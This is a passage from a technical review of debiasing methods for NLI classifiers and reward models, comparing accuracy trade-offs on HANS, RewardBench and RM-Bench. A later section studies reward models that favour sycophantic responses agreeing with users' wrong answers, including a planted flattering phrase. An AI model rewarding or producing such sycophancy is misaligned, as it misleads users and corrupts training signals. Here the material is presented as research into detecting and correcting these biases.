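| Overlap, product | 70.1 | 71.0 | 81.7 | 56.6 | 82.8 |
| Hypothesis, reweighting | 74.7 | 65.7 | 81.6 | 57.5 | 84.3 |
| Hypothesis, product | 73.0 | 63.8 | 81.1 | 56.7 | 83.3 |
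| Length, reweighting | 75.2 | 56.9 | 82.6 | 57.9 | 80.3 |
| Length, product | 73.3 | 59.5 | 82.7 | 57.5 | 80.9 |
| All three, multiplied weights | 71.7 | 54.6 | 82.6 | 57.1 | 84.0 |
| All three, one product | 70.4 | 61.5 | 79.9 | 55.9 | 81.2 |
| Three reweighted models combined | 73.9 | 72.5 | 83.1 | 58.1 | 84.5 |

Correcting for overlap raised accuracy on HANS by five to seven points and lowered it on hypothesis artifacts by three to four. Correcting for length raised accuracy on the length test by half a point at most and lowered it on HANS by four to seven points. All six single corrections lowered the average on other NLI data, sometimes by very little. Liu and colleagues conclude that each correction helped against its own bias, but the product correction for the hypothesis scored slightly below ordinary BERT on hypothesis artifacts.

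Both attempts to combine the corrections in one model left HANS accuracy below that of ordinary BERT. For the multiplied weights, this may be because an example loses most of its weight if any bias-only model can solve it. Suppose an example contradicts the overlap rule and so has a weight of 0.9 under the overlap correction. If the hypothesis-only model gives its true label a probability of 0.8, the combined weight falls to 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18. MultiNLI contains few examples that contradict the overlap rule, so reducing their weight leaves the model little evidence against it.

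The best result came from training three models, each reweighted for one bias, and combining their predictions. This requires running three networks at test time instead of one. Combining networks often improves accuracy even without debiasing, and the comparison did not include combining the predictions of three ordinary BERTs, so it isn't clear how much of the gain came from debiasing.

Adding a second shortcut to the earlier example shows how a correction can backfire. Suppose shortcut A is right on 80% of the unsettled examples and shortcut B on 70%, and the two are independent once the label is known. An ordinary model always gives A's answer, even when B disagrees, because A is more accurate. If a correction removes A and leaves B alone, the model starts to follow B.

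| | In-distribution | A reversed | B reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model, follows A | 94% | 76% | 94% |
| Corrected for A, follows B | 91% | 91% | 79% |

A researcher who tests only on a challenge set for A sees a gain of 15 points and a loss of three. Detecting the new dependence on B requires a challenge set for B, which may not exist.

Li and colleagues (2023) found this pattern in image classifiers, in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*. When an image contained several shortcuts, such as a typical background and an object that often appears with the target, methods that reduced reliance on one could increase reliance on another. *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning* (2024), a survey of shortcuts in large language models, still lists how coexisting shortcuts affect each other as a topic for future research, and adds that the problem is harder when the shortcuts are unknown.

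### Transfer to other NLI datasets

If debiasing makes a model better at inference, the model should also do better on NLI datasets built differently. Zhang, Bai and colleagues tested this in *Mitigating Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Datasets to Improve Cross-dataset Generalization Ability* (2019). They trained DIIN, a strong pre-BERT model, on SNLI or MultiNLI, which are elicited datasets, and evaluated it on two judged datasets, SICK and JOCI.

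Their correction gives each example a weight of $1/b_y$, where $b_y$ is the hypothesis-only probability of the true label, with a smoothing term $\epsilon$ to limit the largest weights:

$$w = \frac{1}{(1-\epsilon)\,b_y + \epsilon}.$$

The maximum weight is 10 with $\epsilon = 0.1$ and 100 with $\epsilon = 0.01$. A larger $\epsilon$ makes the weights more equal and the correction weaker. The table compares ordinary training with the two values of $\epsilon$ that did best on the new datasets or removed the most hypothesis bias.

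| Training data | Correction | Same dataset | SICK | JOCI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | None | 87.0% | 52.1% | 45.6% |
| SNLI | $\epsilon = 0.1$ | 83.6% | 53.5% | 47.8% |
| SNLI | $\epsilon = 0.01$ | 78.9% | 52.7% | 46.2% |
| MultiNLI (matched) | None | 76.2% | 56.7% | 41.2% |
| MultiNLI (matched) | $\epsilon = 0.1$ | 71.5% | 58.4% | 48.8% |
| MultiNLI (matched) | $\epsilon = 0.02$ | 66.7% | 57.2% | 48.6% |

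Debiasing improved transfer, but most of the gains on the new datasets were only one or two points. The in-distribution losses were two to three times those in the BERT experiments even with the weaker correction, and larger with the stronger one. SICK is weak evidence because always guessing its most common label would be right about 57% of the time.

The exception is the model trained on MultiNLI, which gained more than seven points on JOCI. Zhang and colleagues offer a plausible explanation: a hypothesis-only model trained on MultiNLI did worse than chance on JOCI, so MultiNLI's artifacts were misleading there and removing them was bound to help. On SICK, the same artifacts still helped predict the right label, yet the corrected model did slightly better. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that it had learned more about meaning.

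### Tuning on the challenge set

A challenge set measures generalization only if researchers have not used it to design the method. Clark and colleagues tuned learned-mixin's penalty on the test set, and this mattered a great deal for question answering. On AddSent, the version of SQuAD with distracting sentences, ordinary training gave an F1 score of 42.5 and learned-mixin without the penalty gave 42.3. With the penalty, the score rose to 51.8, while the score on ordinary SQuAD fell from 80.6 to 75.9. The best penalty strength ranged from 0.005 on an artificial dataset to 2.0 on SQuAD. Without the challenge set, a developer would have had little basis for choosing a value from this 400-fold range.

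Researchers can also use knowledge of the challenge set to design the bias-only model. For SQuAD, Clark and colleagues used a model that picks the sentence sharing the most informative words with the question. They also tried a version that ignored pronouns and numbers. This relied on knowing how Jia and Liang had built AddSent's distractors, which never repeat pronouns or numbers from the question. The change raised the score of learned-mixin with the penalty from 48.3 to 51.8, and that of the product of experts from 44.4 to 47.2.

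Teney and colleagues (2020) generalized these concerns in *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing*, a paper on visual question answering, where a model answers questions about images. They objected to researchers selecting models on the out-of-distribution test set and to methods that exploit how that set was built. If a common training answer is rare in the test set, a model can score well by avoiding that answer without relying any more on the image. In the two-label example, the model that does the opposite of the shortcut scores 94% on the reversed test in this way, nine points more than the model that ignores the shortcut, but it is just as biased as the original model.

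Two other studies from 2020 did no tuning of their own on HANS. Utama and colleagues note that challenge sets often lack development data, so they kept the penalty strength that Clark and colleagues had chosen for learned-mixin on HANS. Their own method has no such setting. *Learning to Model and Ignore Dataset Bias with Mixed Capacity Ensembles* (2020) describes experiments that used the same settings for HANS as for MultiNLI's hard subset and tested every model on both. A model that overcorrected for one bias would be less likely to do well on both tests. But HANS was a public benchmark, so a research group could still keep the ideas that worked on it and drop the others without tuning any settings.

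### Would a meaningless correction help too?

A gain on a challenge set does not prove that the correction worked for the reason its designers had in mind. In *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, Shrestha and colleagues (2020) studied methods that train a model to look at the parts of an image that people find relevant to the question. Training the model to look at random, irrelevant parts led to similar improvements. They concluded that the methods worked as regularization, meaning that they made it harder for the model to fit the training data too closely, including its language shortcuts.

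In a related check for NLI, Utama and colleagues trained the main model on the teacher's unscaled probabilities, so the training used no information about word overlap. HANS accuracy still rose from 61.1% to 64.4%, a gain of 3.3 points compared with 8 for the full method. Soft targets alone therefore seem to account for a substantial part of the full method's gain, and the bias information for the rest. A stricter control would apply the full method after shuffling the bias-only model's probabilities among the training examples.

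### How much do results vary between runs?

Some apparent gains could also be due to chance. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2020), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, pointed out that BERT's results on HANS vary widely between training runs with nearly the same accuracy on MultiNLI. In response, Utama and colleagues repeated every experiment five times. Clark and colleagues had also noticed high variance on HANS and suspected that the product and learned-mixin methods made it worse.

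The variation is largest in the parts of HANS that matter most for debiasing. For *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*, Michael Mendelson and Yonatan Belinkov reimplemented several debiasing methods and trained five ordinary BERTs on MultiNLI. On the lexical overlap cases where the rule gives the wrong answer, the ordinary models averaged 38.9% accuracy with a standard deviation of 18.8 points, so one of them could easily outscore a debiased model by chance.

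This makes the ranking of the methods doubtful. Reweighting beat the product of experts by 1.3 points on HANS in Clark and colleagues' BERT experiment, but the product of experts had a standard deviation of 2.6 points in Utama and colleagues' runs. The 8-point gains that Utama and colleagues found are much more reliable because, with five runs each, they are at least six times their standard errors.

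Repeated runs also confirm that the debiased models still relied heavily on the shortcut. With a bias-only model built on overlap features, Mendelson and Belinkov found that debiased focal loss raised accuracy on the difficult subsequence cases from 6.5% to 28.4%, and product of experts raised it to 17.4%, both well below the 50% expected from guessing.

### The bias inside the model

Better answers might suggest that a debiased model no longer encodes the shortcut. Mendelson and Belinkov tested this with a probe, a simple classifier that predicts some property of a sentence pair from the model's internal representation of it.

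1. Train BERT on an NLI dataset, with or without debiasing, and freeze it.
2. Collect pairs that have the shortcut feature, such as a hypothesis whose words all occur in the premise, and equally many that lack it.
3. Train a linear classifier to tell the two groups apart from BERT's representations.
4. Measure how easily it learns to do so.

They measure how easy a feature is to extract using compression, which compares the number of bits needed to send someone the correct answers with and without the representations. A value of 1 means the representations don't help, and higher values mean the feature is easier to extract.

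For word overlap on MultiNLI, compression was 1.4 for a network with random weights, 1.9 for pretrained BERT and 3.2 after ordinary NLI training. Debiasing raised it further, to between 3.6 and 4.9. Strengthening debiased focal loss by raising its exponent from 1 to 4 also made word overlap easier to extract.

Mendelson and Belinkov compared gains in robustness with compression in seven combinations of bias and dataset. The correlation was positive in six, from 0.29 to 0.76, and negative in one, −0.26 for negation words on MultiNLI. Each correlation rests on only six to eight models, and none is significant at the 5% level by itself. One exception among individual methods was confidence regularization on SNLI, which improved accuracy on HANS and made word overlap slightly harder to extract.

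The finding makes sense if a model has to detect that two sentences share all their words before it can decide to check the word order more carefully. A probe also shows only that information is present, not that the model uses it to choose a label. Mendelson and Belinkov accept that easier extraction isn't necessarily bad, since information about negation, for example, could help a model generalize. But their result means that a high HANS score isn't evidence that debiasing has erased the shortcut feature. If the feature is still there, later training on biased data might teach the model to rely on it again, although they did not test this.

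### Two later studies

In *When and Why Does Bias Mitigation Work?*, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) found that discouraging a model from using one shortcut could increase its reliance on other, hidden biases, and that even removing all the shallow features in a dataset might not teach it the intended task. The concern about substitution therefore applies to language as well as images. The findings also make it less likely that listing enough known biases would solve the problem, because a model without shortcuts must still be able to learn the harder features from its data.

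The other study, published in April 2026, found much smaller changes. Mathew trained ELECTRA-small on SNLI with the reweighting method that his paper calls product of experts. Accuracy fell from 89.3% to 89.1%, and the share of predictions that agreed with a hypothesis-only model fell from 49.9% to 45.0%. There are several reasons to doubt that this result shows debiasing with almost no loss of accuracy.

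The paper gives the hypothesis-only model's accuracy as 57.7% in some places and 45.8% in another. The first figure is incompatible with the reported agreement of 45.0%, because if one model is right on 57.7% of examples and another on 89.1%, both must be right, and so agree, on at least 46.8%. The second figure is possible, but it would mean that the hypothesis-only model missed most of the artifacts in SNLI, since ELECTRA-small had reached 69.4% from the hypothesis alone in earlier work. A correction based on such a weak model would probably lower accuracy only slightly and remove little of the bias.

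Mathew also reports better accuracy on 150 SNLI examples with negation and high word overlap, 82.7% against 78.9%, but the difference is only about six examples. The paper reports no HANS results and no measure of variation across repeated runs, and it labels the figure comparing correction strengths as simulated. It therefore gives no good reason to think that debiasing has come to have smaller downsides or broader benefits since the BERT experiments.

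## Do debiased reward models show the same costs and narrow gains?

On fixed benchmarks, debiased reward models show much the same trade-off as debiased NLI models. Corrections usually lower accuracy on pairs where the targeted bias favours the better response and raise it on pairs where the bias favours the worse one. These changes often nearly cancel in the average, so the trade-off tends not to show in overall scores. It is less clear how far the gains extend beyond the targeted biases, because most studies measure little else.

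### What RewardBench and RM-Bench measure

RewardBench gives a reward model a prompt and two responses and counts how often the better response gets the higher score. Its 2,985 pairs cover chat, safety and reasoning. The better response is longer in some pairs and shorter in others, so researchers can check the two groups separately.

RM-Bench, which Liu, Yao and colleagues introduced in 2024, controls style from the start. It covers chat, mathematics, code and safety, and it provides correct and incorrect responses in different styles. This gives three levels of difficulty:

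- **Easy:** the correct response has the better formatting.
- **Normal:** both responses have the same formatting.
- **Hard:** the incorrect response has the better formatting.

The Hard level is a challenge set for style, much as the non-entailment half of HANS is a challenge set for word overlap. *SteerRM* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested six published reward models with 8-billion-parameter backbones. Their average accuracy was 88% on Easy, 74% on Normal and 46% on Hard, below the 50% expected from guessing.

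### Gains on hard pairs and losses on easy ones

Developers can apply several corrections to a reward model without retraining it. The simplest is a length penalty, which subtracts 0.001 from the score for every character in the response. *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (Huang, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) instead fits a smooth curve of score against length and subtracts the curve from the scores.

Sun and colleagues change the model's internal states using a sparse autoencoder. This network converts an internal state into a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once, and can then rebuild the state from that list.

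1. A language model writes 500 answers in Markdown, which marks headings, lists and bold text, and a plain version of each with the same words.
2. The researchers rank the features by how strongly and consistently they respond to the Markdown version.
3. When the reward model scores a response, they set the top ten features to zero and rebuild the state.

Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, find the neurons whose activity correlates most strongly with a surface feature and replace that activity with its median value, so that it is the same for both responses in a pair. They target length, paragraph breaks, word overlap with the prompt, exclamation marks and bold text.

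The table shows percent accuracy on RM-Bench. Shinoda and colleagues used FsfairX, a published reward model, to compare three of the corrections.

| Reward model | Correction | Easy | Normal | Hard | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of six models | None | 88.1 | 74.2 | 46.2 | 69.5 |
| | Zeroing formatting features | 83.0 | 73.1 | 53.5 | 69.9 |
| FsfairX | None | 88.4 | 75.7 | 49.8 | 71.3 |
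| | Length penalty | 82.4 | 77.1 | 59.6 | 73.0 |
| | Subtracting the length curve | 59.6 | 74.1 | 80.1 | 71.3 |
| | Editing neurons | 89.0 | 75.7 | 49.0 | 71.2 |

Subtracting the length curve lowered FsfairX's score by 29 points on Easy and raised it by 30 on Hard, leaving the overall score unchanged. The corrected model is about as biased as the original, but in the opposite direction. It resembles the NLI model that does the opposite of the shortcut in the toy calculation.

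*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) reports a likely reason, found by applying the same correction to five reward models. Across responses to many different prompts, the correction cut the average correlation between score and length from 0.32 to 0.04. But a reward model only has to compare responses to the same prompt. Within prompts, the correlation was 0.10 before the correction and 0.12 after it, and four of the five models now favoured shorter responses. Part of the correlation across prompts presumably reflects differences between the prompts, which cancel out when two responses to the same prompt are compared.

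Editing neurons seems to avoid the trade-off, which Shinoda and colleagues present as its main advantage, but it hardly changed FsfairX's accuracy. Accuracy moved by less than a point at every level of RM-Bench and rose from 86.7% to 86.8% on RewardBench. The edit affected about 1,900 of the model's 2.2 million neurons. In a smaller reward model, where it affected about 21,000, accuracy rose by 1.9 points on the Hard level and fell by 0.5 on the Easy level. The researchers chose the number of neurons using 500 RewardBench pairs, which would favour settings that preserve accuracy on the rest of RewardBench.

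Zeroing the formatting features lowered accuracy on Normal by one point. The two responses in a Normal pair have the same formatting, so this loss can't come from giving up a formatting shortcut. Either the features carry some information about content, or rebuilding the internal state adds errors. The loss was much larger when Sun and colleagues found the features in one reward model and zeroed them in another. One model, Tulu, gained 28 points on Hard but lost 38 on Easy and 10 on Normal, and its overall accuracy fell from 66.5% to 60.0%. Sun and colleagues suggest that Tulu also used these features to judge clarity or structure.

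### Penalizing the bias during training

In *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025) train the reward model to discard information about the bias, aiming to catch nonlinear dependence as well as linear. ODIN (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) and the method of Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025) penalize the correlation between score and length, which measures only linear dependence.

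They add a small classifier that sees the difference $h$ between the reward model's internal states for the two responses and predicts whether the chosen one is longer. Write $b_i$ for the correct answer on pair $i$, $q$ for the classifier's probability and $B$ for the number of pairs in a training batch. The loss is

$$L = L_{\text{BT}} + \lambda\,\frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\Big[\log q(b_i \mid h_i) - \frac{1}{B}\sum_{j=1}^{B}\log q(b_j \mid h_i)\Big],$$

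where $L_{\text{BT}}$ is the Bradley-Terry loss and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. (The paper prints the penalty with the opposite sign, which would encourage the bias.) The term in brackets compares the classifier's log-probability for the correct answer with its average over all the answers in the batch. Suppose the chosen response is longer in half of the pairs. If the classifier gives the correct answer a probability of 0.9, the term is 1.10. If it can only guess, the term is 0. The classifier keeps training to predict length, while the reward model trains to make that prediction harder.

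Li and colleagues trained reward models on 80,000 preference pairs in which the chosen response was, on average, 84 tokens shorter than the rejected one. Ordinary training still produced a correlation of 0.53 between score and length on RM-Bench. Setting $\lambda = 1$ lowered the correlation to 0.47, below the results for Bu and colleagues' method and Shen and colleagues' product of experts. The reduction is modest, and because the correlation is measured across prompts, it may be weak evidence about comparisons within a pair.

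Raising the penalty strength $\lambda$ from 1 to 10 clearly lowered accuracy on RewardBench, which Li and colleagues call over-correction. On RM-Bench, accuracy on Hard rose from 47.9% to 64.4%, while accuracy on Easy fell from 88.9% to 74.9%. The reported overall score rose from 69.4% to 70.2%, but averaging the three difficulty levels gives 70.1% and 70.2%, so there may have been no overall gain. Li and colleagues used $\lambda = 1$ in their main experiments because RewardBench accuracy peaked there, but a developer who looked only at RM-Bench might have chosen the stronger penalty.

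They also tested the method on biases they planted. In one experiment, about 2% of the training pairs contained two versions of the same answer, with the bold or list version falsely marked as better. After ordinary training, the reward model preferred bold text 89.0% of the time and lists 92.5% of the time. With the penalty, both figures fell to about 52% or less. Accuracy rose by 6.5 to 8.7 points in three of RewardBench's four categories and fell from 98.3% to 93.0% in the fourth.

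For sycophancy, they added "Yes, you are right." to some of the responses in the training data. When 40% of the responses were candidates for the phrase and it went to the chosen response 70% of the time, the penalty raised overall accuracy from 83.6% to 88.0%. But accuracy also rose, from 86.1% to 88.7%, when the phrase went to the chosen response exactly half the time, which left no bias in the labels to remove. Some of the gain therefore probably comes from a general effect on training, as with the meaningless corrections in visual question answering.

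### Why accuracy can rise after debiasing

RewardBench and RM-Bench are out-of-distribution tests because, unlike the ordinary NLI test sets, they don't come from the same source as the training data. RM-Bench also gives Easy and Hard equal weight, so, as on HANS, a model loses no accuracy on average by ignoring the shortcut. Its accuracy can rise if the shortcut had been overriding better evidence.

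Zeroing the formatting features lowered accuracy by 5.1 points on Easy and raised it by 7.3 on Hard. If these changes held for other data, the correction would lower accuracy when the better-formatted response was correct in more than about 59% of the pairs that differ in formatting. At that share, the losses and gains would cancel, since 0.59 × 5.1 ≈ 0.41 × 7.3.

| Correction | Test | Change where the bias helps | Change where the bias misleads | Break-even share |
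|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zeroing formatting features, six models | RM-Bench | −5.1 | +7.3 | 59% |
| Subtracting the length curve, FsfairX | RM-Bench | −28.8 | +30.3 | 51% |
| Length penalty, FsfairX | RM-Bench | −6.0 | +9.7 | 62% |
| Length penalty, FsfairX | RewardBench | −1.7 | +7.2 | 81% |

The same length penalty breaks even at 62% on one benchmark and 81% on the other, so the estimate depends a lot on the pairs. Still, the figures show that a correction could raise a benchmark score while lowering accuracy on preference data in which annotators often chose the longer or better-formatted response.

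The direct test is accuracy on held-out pairs from the original preference data. Fein and colleagues, Shinoda and colleagues, and Sun and colleagues all modify published reward models and mainly report results on benchmarks and purpose-built tests. Li and colleagues come closer in their sycophancy experiment, where accuracy on a clean evaluation set rose from 84.4% to 87.4%. But that set lacks the phrase planted in the training data, so it doesn't share the training data's bias.

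Singhal and colleagues did run such a test in 2023, and balancing the data by length lowered accuracy. Bu and colleagues also observed in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency* that methods for separating length from quality often overcorrect and then perform poorly, as Fein and colleagues report. The claim that reward models can be debiased without losing accuracy is therefore based mostly on tests that could not have detected the loss seen in NLI.

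### Which biases can a simple correction remove?

Fein and colleagues compared several biases in the same five reward models. Four of the models were close to the state of the art, and the fifth was an older model built on DeBERTa, a relative of BERT. Their correction assumes that a bias corresponds to a single direction in the reward model's last internal state. To find the direction for length, they average the states for long correct answers, subtract the average for short correct answers and scale the result to length 1. If $p$ is this direction and $h$ is the state for a new response, the corrected state is

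$$h' = h - (p^{\top}h)\,p.$$

After this step, no response has any component along $p$, so two responses can't differ in that respect.

To measure length bias, they gave the reward models pairs of correct and incorrect solutions to school mathematics problems. Each correct solution had a normal version, averaging 171 words, and a wordy version, averaging 477. The incorrect solutions averaged 184 words. An unbiased model should choose the correct solution equally often whether it is the normal or the wordy version.

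| Reward model | Normal version, before | Normal version, after | Wordy version, before | Wordy version, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 45.8% | 83.7% | 46.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 78.9% | 67.5% | 75.9% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 81.9% | 56.2% | 75.5% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 75.3% | 67.7% | 69.8% |

The older model preferred long answers, and without that preference its choices were no better than guesses. The four newer models instead penalized wordy solutions, even correct ones. Fein and colleagues attribute this to the developers' efforts to remove length bias from the training data, so it may be another case of over-correction. However, an 8-billion-parameter language model wrote the wordy versions, and any mistakes it added would justify some of the penalty.

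On RewardBench 2, the scores of the same four newer models correlated with answer length at between 0.27 and 0.47, and the correction raised all four correlations slightly. A researcher who measured length bias only by correlation would conclude that these models favoured long answers and that the correction had made the bias worse.

Hedging correct answers with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" lowered the models' accuracy by 22.6 points on average, and the correction removed nearly all of this loss. But it also weakened a justified preference. When Skywork-Qwen-8B could identify the correct answer to a mathematics question, it originally preferred the direct version to the hedged one every time, but after the correction it did so only 73.6% of the time. Results were more mixed for position bias, a preference for answers in a certain place in a list. In multiple-choice questions, the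 correction clearly reduced this bias in three of the five models.

Fein and colleagues report that none of these corrections significantly reduced accuracy on RewardBench 2, but their test counted any loss smaller than five points as acceptable, and five points is about the gap between the first and fifth models on the leaderboard. The actual changes were smaller. The length correction lowered accuracy by about two points for two of the models and by less than one point for the others, similar to the losses on MultiNLI. In a best-of-64 test on mathematics problems, average accuracy rose from 62.1% to 62.8%, but the whole gain came from the older DeBERTa model.

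These results also cast doubt on Sun and colleagues' conclusion that debiasing requires a sparse autoencoder. They compared their method with subtracting an average "Markdown minus plain" direction from the models' internal states, which reduced most of the models to near-random accuracy. But they subtracted the same vector from every response, which leaves the difference between two responses unchanged at that layer. Fein and colleagues subtracted a different amount from each response, depending on how much of the direction it contained, and their models mostly kept their accuracy.

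### Sycophancy and familiar writing styles

The same approach failed for sycophancy. Fein and colleagues took questions that a reward model could answer correctly and had the user suggest a wrong answer. The models then preferred a response that agreed with the user, at rates ranging from 24% to 63% across models.

Removing a direction for agreement often reduced agreement with wrong suggestions, but it also reduced agreement with correct ones. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions from many subjects, AllenAI-Llama-8B's agreement with wrong suggestions fell from 50.0% to 36.2%. On questions it would otherwise have got wrong, its agreement with correct suggestions fell from 82.6% to 37.2%. On mathematics questions, however, agreement with wrong suggestions rose from 75.6% to 88.7%, while agreement with correct ones fell from 96.3% to 27.6%.

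A reward model's internal states may not contain a simple signal that separates agreement with a correct user from agreement with a mistaken one. Fein and colleagues trained a linear classifier to make this distinction, and its ranking of the examples scored between 0.49 and 0.77, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. A similar classifier for length scored between 0.84 and 1.00. A correction for sycophancy would have to account for whether the user is right, which a single direction for agreement doesn't capture.

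Stopping a reward model from endorsing a user's false belief is a much harder problem than the one Li and colleagues solved. Their version of sycophancy was a fixed phrase, which a model can detect without knowing anything about the subject. Success on that test is weak evidence that their method would work on the harder problem.

The reward models also favoured text that resembled the output of certain language models. To measure this, Fein and colleagues calculated how probable each response was under one language model compared with a panel of others. This relative probability's correlation with the reward averaged only about 0.1 but reached 0.37 for one combination. They classify this bias as resistant to linear correction because style is hard to separate from content. Their evidence for that is weaker than for sycophancy. After they removed one direction, a classifier for style scored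 between 0.53 and 0.62, while the classifier for length scored between 0.51 and 0.77. By this measure, style was no harder to remove than length.

### Effects on other biases

In NLI, correcting BERT for sentence length made it rely more on word overlap. Shinoda and colleagues ran the closest check for reward models, testing two length-only corrections on other surface features. For each feature, they selected RewardBench pairs in which the better response had less of it, so a model that preferred the feature would choose the wrong response. The table gives FsfairX's accuracy on these pairs.

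| Feature | No correction | Length penalty | Subtracting the length curve | Editing neurons for all five features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 77.9% | 85.1% | 86.0% | 78.0% |
| Paragraph breaks | 75.6% | 86.6% | 87.0% | 74.9% |
| Overlap with the prompt | 82.5% | 86.0% | 86.4% | 83.3% |
| Exclamation marks | 71.1% | 77.3% | 78.4% | 72.2% |

Correcting only for length improved accuracy on all the other features in the table. This is encouraging, but longer responses tend to have more paragraphs and more room for exclamation marks, so a length correction partly targets these features too. The gains also depended on the reward model. The smaller model had almost no length bias on RewardBench, and subtracting the length curve lowered its accuracy on the paragraph pairs from 90.7% to 87.5%.

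Li and colleagues combined corrections for two less closely related biases, length and sycophancy (the planted phrase). They tested the models on pairs in which the rejected response began with the phrase. When 40% of the training responses were candidates for the phrase, accuracy was 82.6% after ordinary training, 88.6% with the sycophancy correction alone and 84.4% with both corrections. Adding the length correction undid most of the gain. The combined model was still better than the ordinary one on both biases, unlike the BERT models with combined corrections, which fell below ordinary BERT on HANS.

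Sun and colleagues applied their procedure to politeness as well as formatting. Adding polite phrases to the rejected responses lowered one reward model's accuracy from 65.5% to 61.0%, and the correction restored it to 66.0%. This shows that the procedure can target another bias, but not how correcting only for formatting affects politeness bias. Fein and colleagues likewise test each correction on its own bias and on RewardBench 2. If removing length bias made a reward model more sycophantic, an overall benchmark score could easily fail to show it.

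## Can a bias be removed before anyone has named it?

In NLI, researchers have partly removed some simple biases without specifying them in advance. Their methods raised BERT's accuracy on HANS about as much as corrections designed for word overlap did. But developers often still need to know the bias to choose good settings. Researchers have barely tested the approach on reward models, where noisy preference labels would probably make it less effective.

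### Why a weak model might find the shortcut

These methods assume that shortcuts are simpler than the intended task. If so, a network should learn the shortcuts first, and a network too small to learn the task should still be able to learn them. A deliberately limited model can then replace the hand-built bias-only model. If the limited model is confident about an example, the example probably fits a shortcut when the model is right and contradicts one when it is wrong.

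Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (2020), in *Towards Debiasing NLU Models from Unknown Biases*, tested this by adding a code for one of the labels to the hypothesis in 30% of MultiNLI's training examples. The code matched the true label in 60% to 90% of those examples, depending on the experiment. Early in training, BERT got almost all test examples right when the code was correct and almost all wrong when it was incorrect. This supports the assumption, but only for a single-character shortcut.

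*Learning from others' mistakes* describes a check on real shortcuts. The researchers trained a network with 4 million parameters on MultiNLI and examined 1,000 training examples on which it was confidently wrong. In 43% of them, it answered "contradiction" and the hypothesis contained a negation. In another 43%, it answered "entailment" and the two sentences shared many words, usually five or more. The two best-known shortcuts could therefore explain most of these errors. But the researchers were looking for these shortcuts, and long sentences often share five words anyway.

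### Training briefly or using a small network

Utama and colleagues limit the training data:

1. Train a copy of the main model on 2,000 random MultiNLI examples, going through them three times.
2. Record its predicted probabilities on the remaining training examples.
3. Use these as the bias-only probabilities in reweighting, product of experts or confidence regularization.
4. Optionally, weaken the correction gradually while the main model trains.

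Stopping ordinary training early would be simpler, but the resulting model gave most of its answers a probability of only about 40%. Training repeatedly on a small sample produced more confident predictions.

The last step, annealing, raises the recorded probabilities to a power that falls from 1 to 0.8 during training, then rescales them. By the end, (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) has become (0.73, 0.14, 0.14). Lowering the power further is risky. In an experiment on Quora questions, lowering it to 0 left the main model about as biased as ordinary training does.

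*Learning from others' mistakes* instead limits the size of the network. Its 4-million-parameter model trains on all of MultiNLI and reaches 67% accuracy, compared with 84% for BERT base, which has 110 million parameters. The researchers then freeze it and use it in a product of experts. *End-to-End Self-Debiasing Framework for Robust NLU Training* (Ghaddar, Langlais and colleagues, 2021) avoids a separate network by deriving the bias model from the main model's shallow representations and training both at once.

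### Training a small and a large model together

*Learning to Model and Ignore Dataset Bias with Mixed Capacity Ensembles* also trains both models at once, but uses a separate small model that largely ignores word order. The loss is

$$L = L_{\text{combined}} + 0.2\,L_{\text{small}},$$

where the first term applies to the product of the two models' predictions and the second to the small model alone. Either model could learn a simple pattern, but only the small model gets extra credit for it, so training should leave the simple patterns to the small model and the complex ones to BERT.

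To keep BERT from also learning the simple patterns, the researchers refit the last layer of each model on every batch, so that each model predicts the label as well as it can by itself. If both models use negation, each prediction then includes the full effect of negation, and the product counts it twice. Training can lower the loss by removing negation from one of the models. This step added little on NLI, where accuracy without it was 0.3 points lower on MultiNLI's hard subset and 0.2 points lower on HANS.

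### One bias expert per label

Jeon and colleagues argue that a weak model with three labels is a poor detector of bias. Its probabilities must add up to one, so it may be confident that a pair is neutral merely because it sees neither negation nor word overlap. They use several small networks:

1. Train an ordinary small model on all three labels and record the probability $q$ it gives to each example's true label.
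2. For each label, train a "bias expert", another small network that answers yes or no, such as "contradiction" or "not contradiction".
3. Weight each example by $q^{0.2}$ if it has the expert's label and by $(1-q)^{0.2}$ otherwise.
4. Apply a softmax to the three experts' outputs and use the result in a product of experts.

If $q$ is 0.9, the example has a weight of 0.98 for its own label's expert and 0.63 for the other two. Each expert therefore concentrates on easy examples of its own label.

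### Results beside those of known-bias methods

The first ten rows of the table come from a comparison by Jeon and colleagues, which includes earlier published results. The last three come from the mixed-capacity experiments, which used the mismatched MultiNLI set. All the main models are BERT base.

| Correction | Bias named in advance | MultiNLI | HANS |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 84.5% | 62.4% |
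| Reweighting | Word overlap | 83.5% | 69.2% |
| Product of experts | Word overlap | 82.9% | 67.9% |
| Confidence regularization | Word overlap | 84.3% | 69.1% |
| Brief training, reweighting | None | 82.3% | 69.7% |
| Brief training, product of experts | None | 81.9% | 66.8% |
| Brief training, confidence regularization | None | 84.3% | 67.1% |
| Small network, product of experts | None | 83.3% | 67.9% |
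| Shallow representations of the main model | None | 83.2% | 71.2% |
| Bias experts | None | 82.7% | 72.6% |
| None (mixed-capacity study) | | 84.3% | 61.0% |
| Product of experts | Hypothesis artifacts | 76.9% | 62.2% |
| Small and large model together | None | 83.3% | 64.4% |

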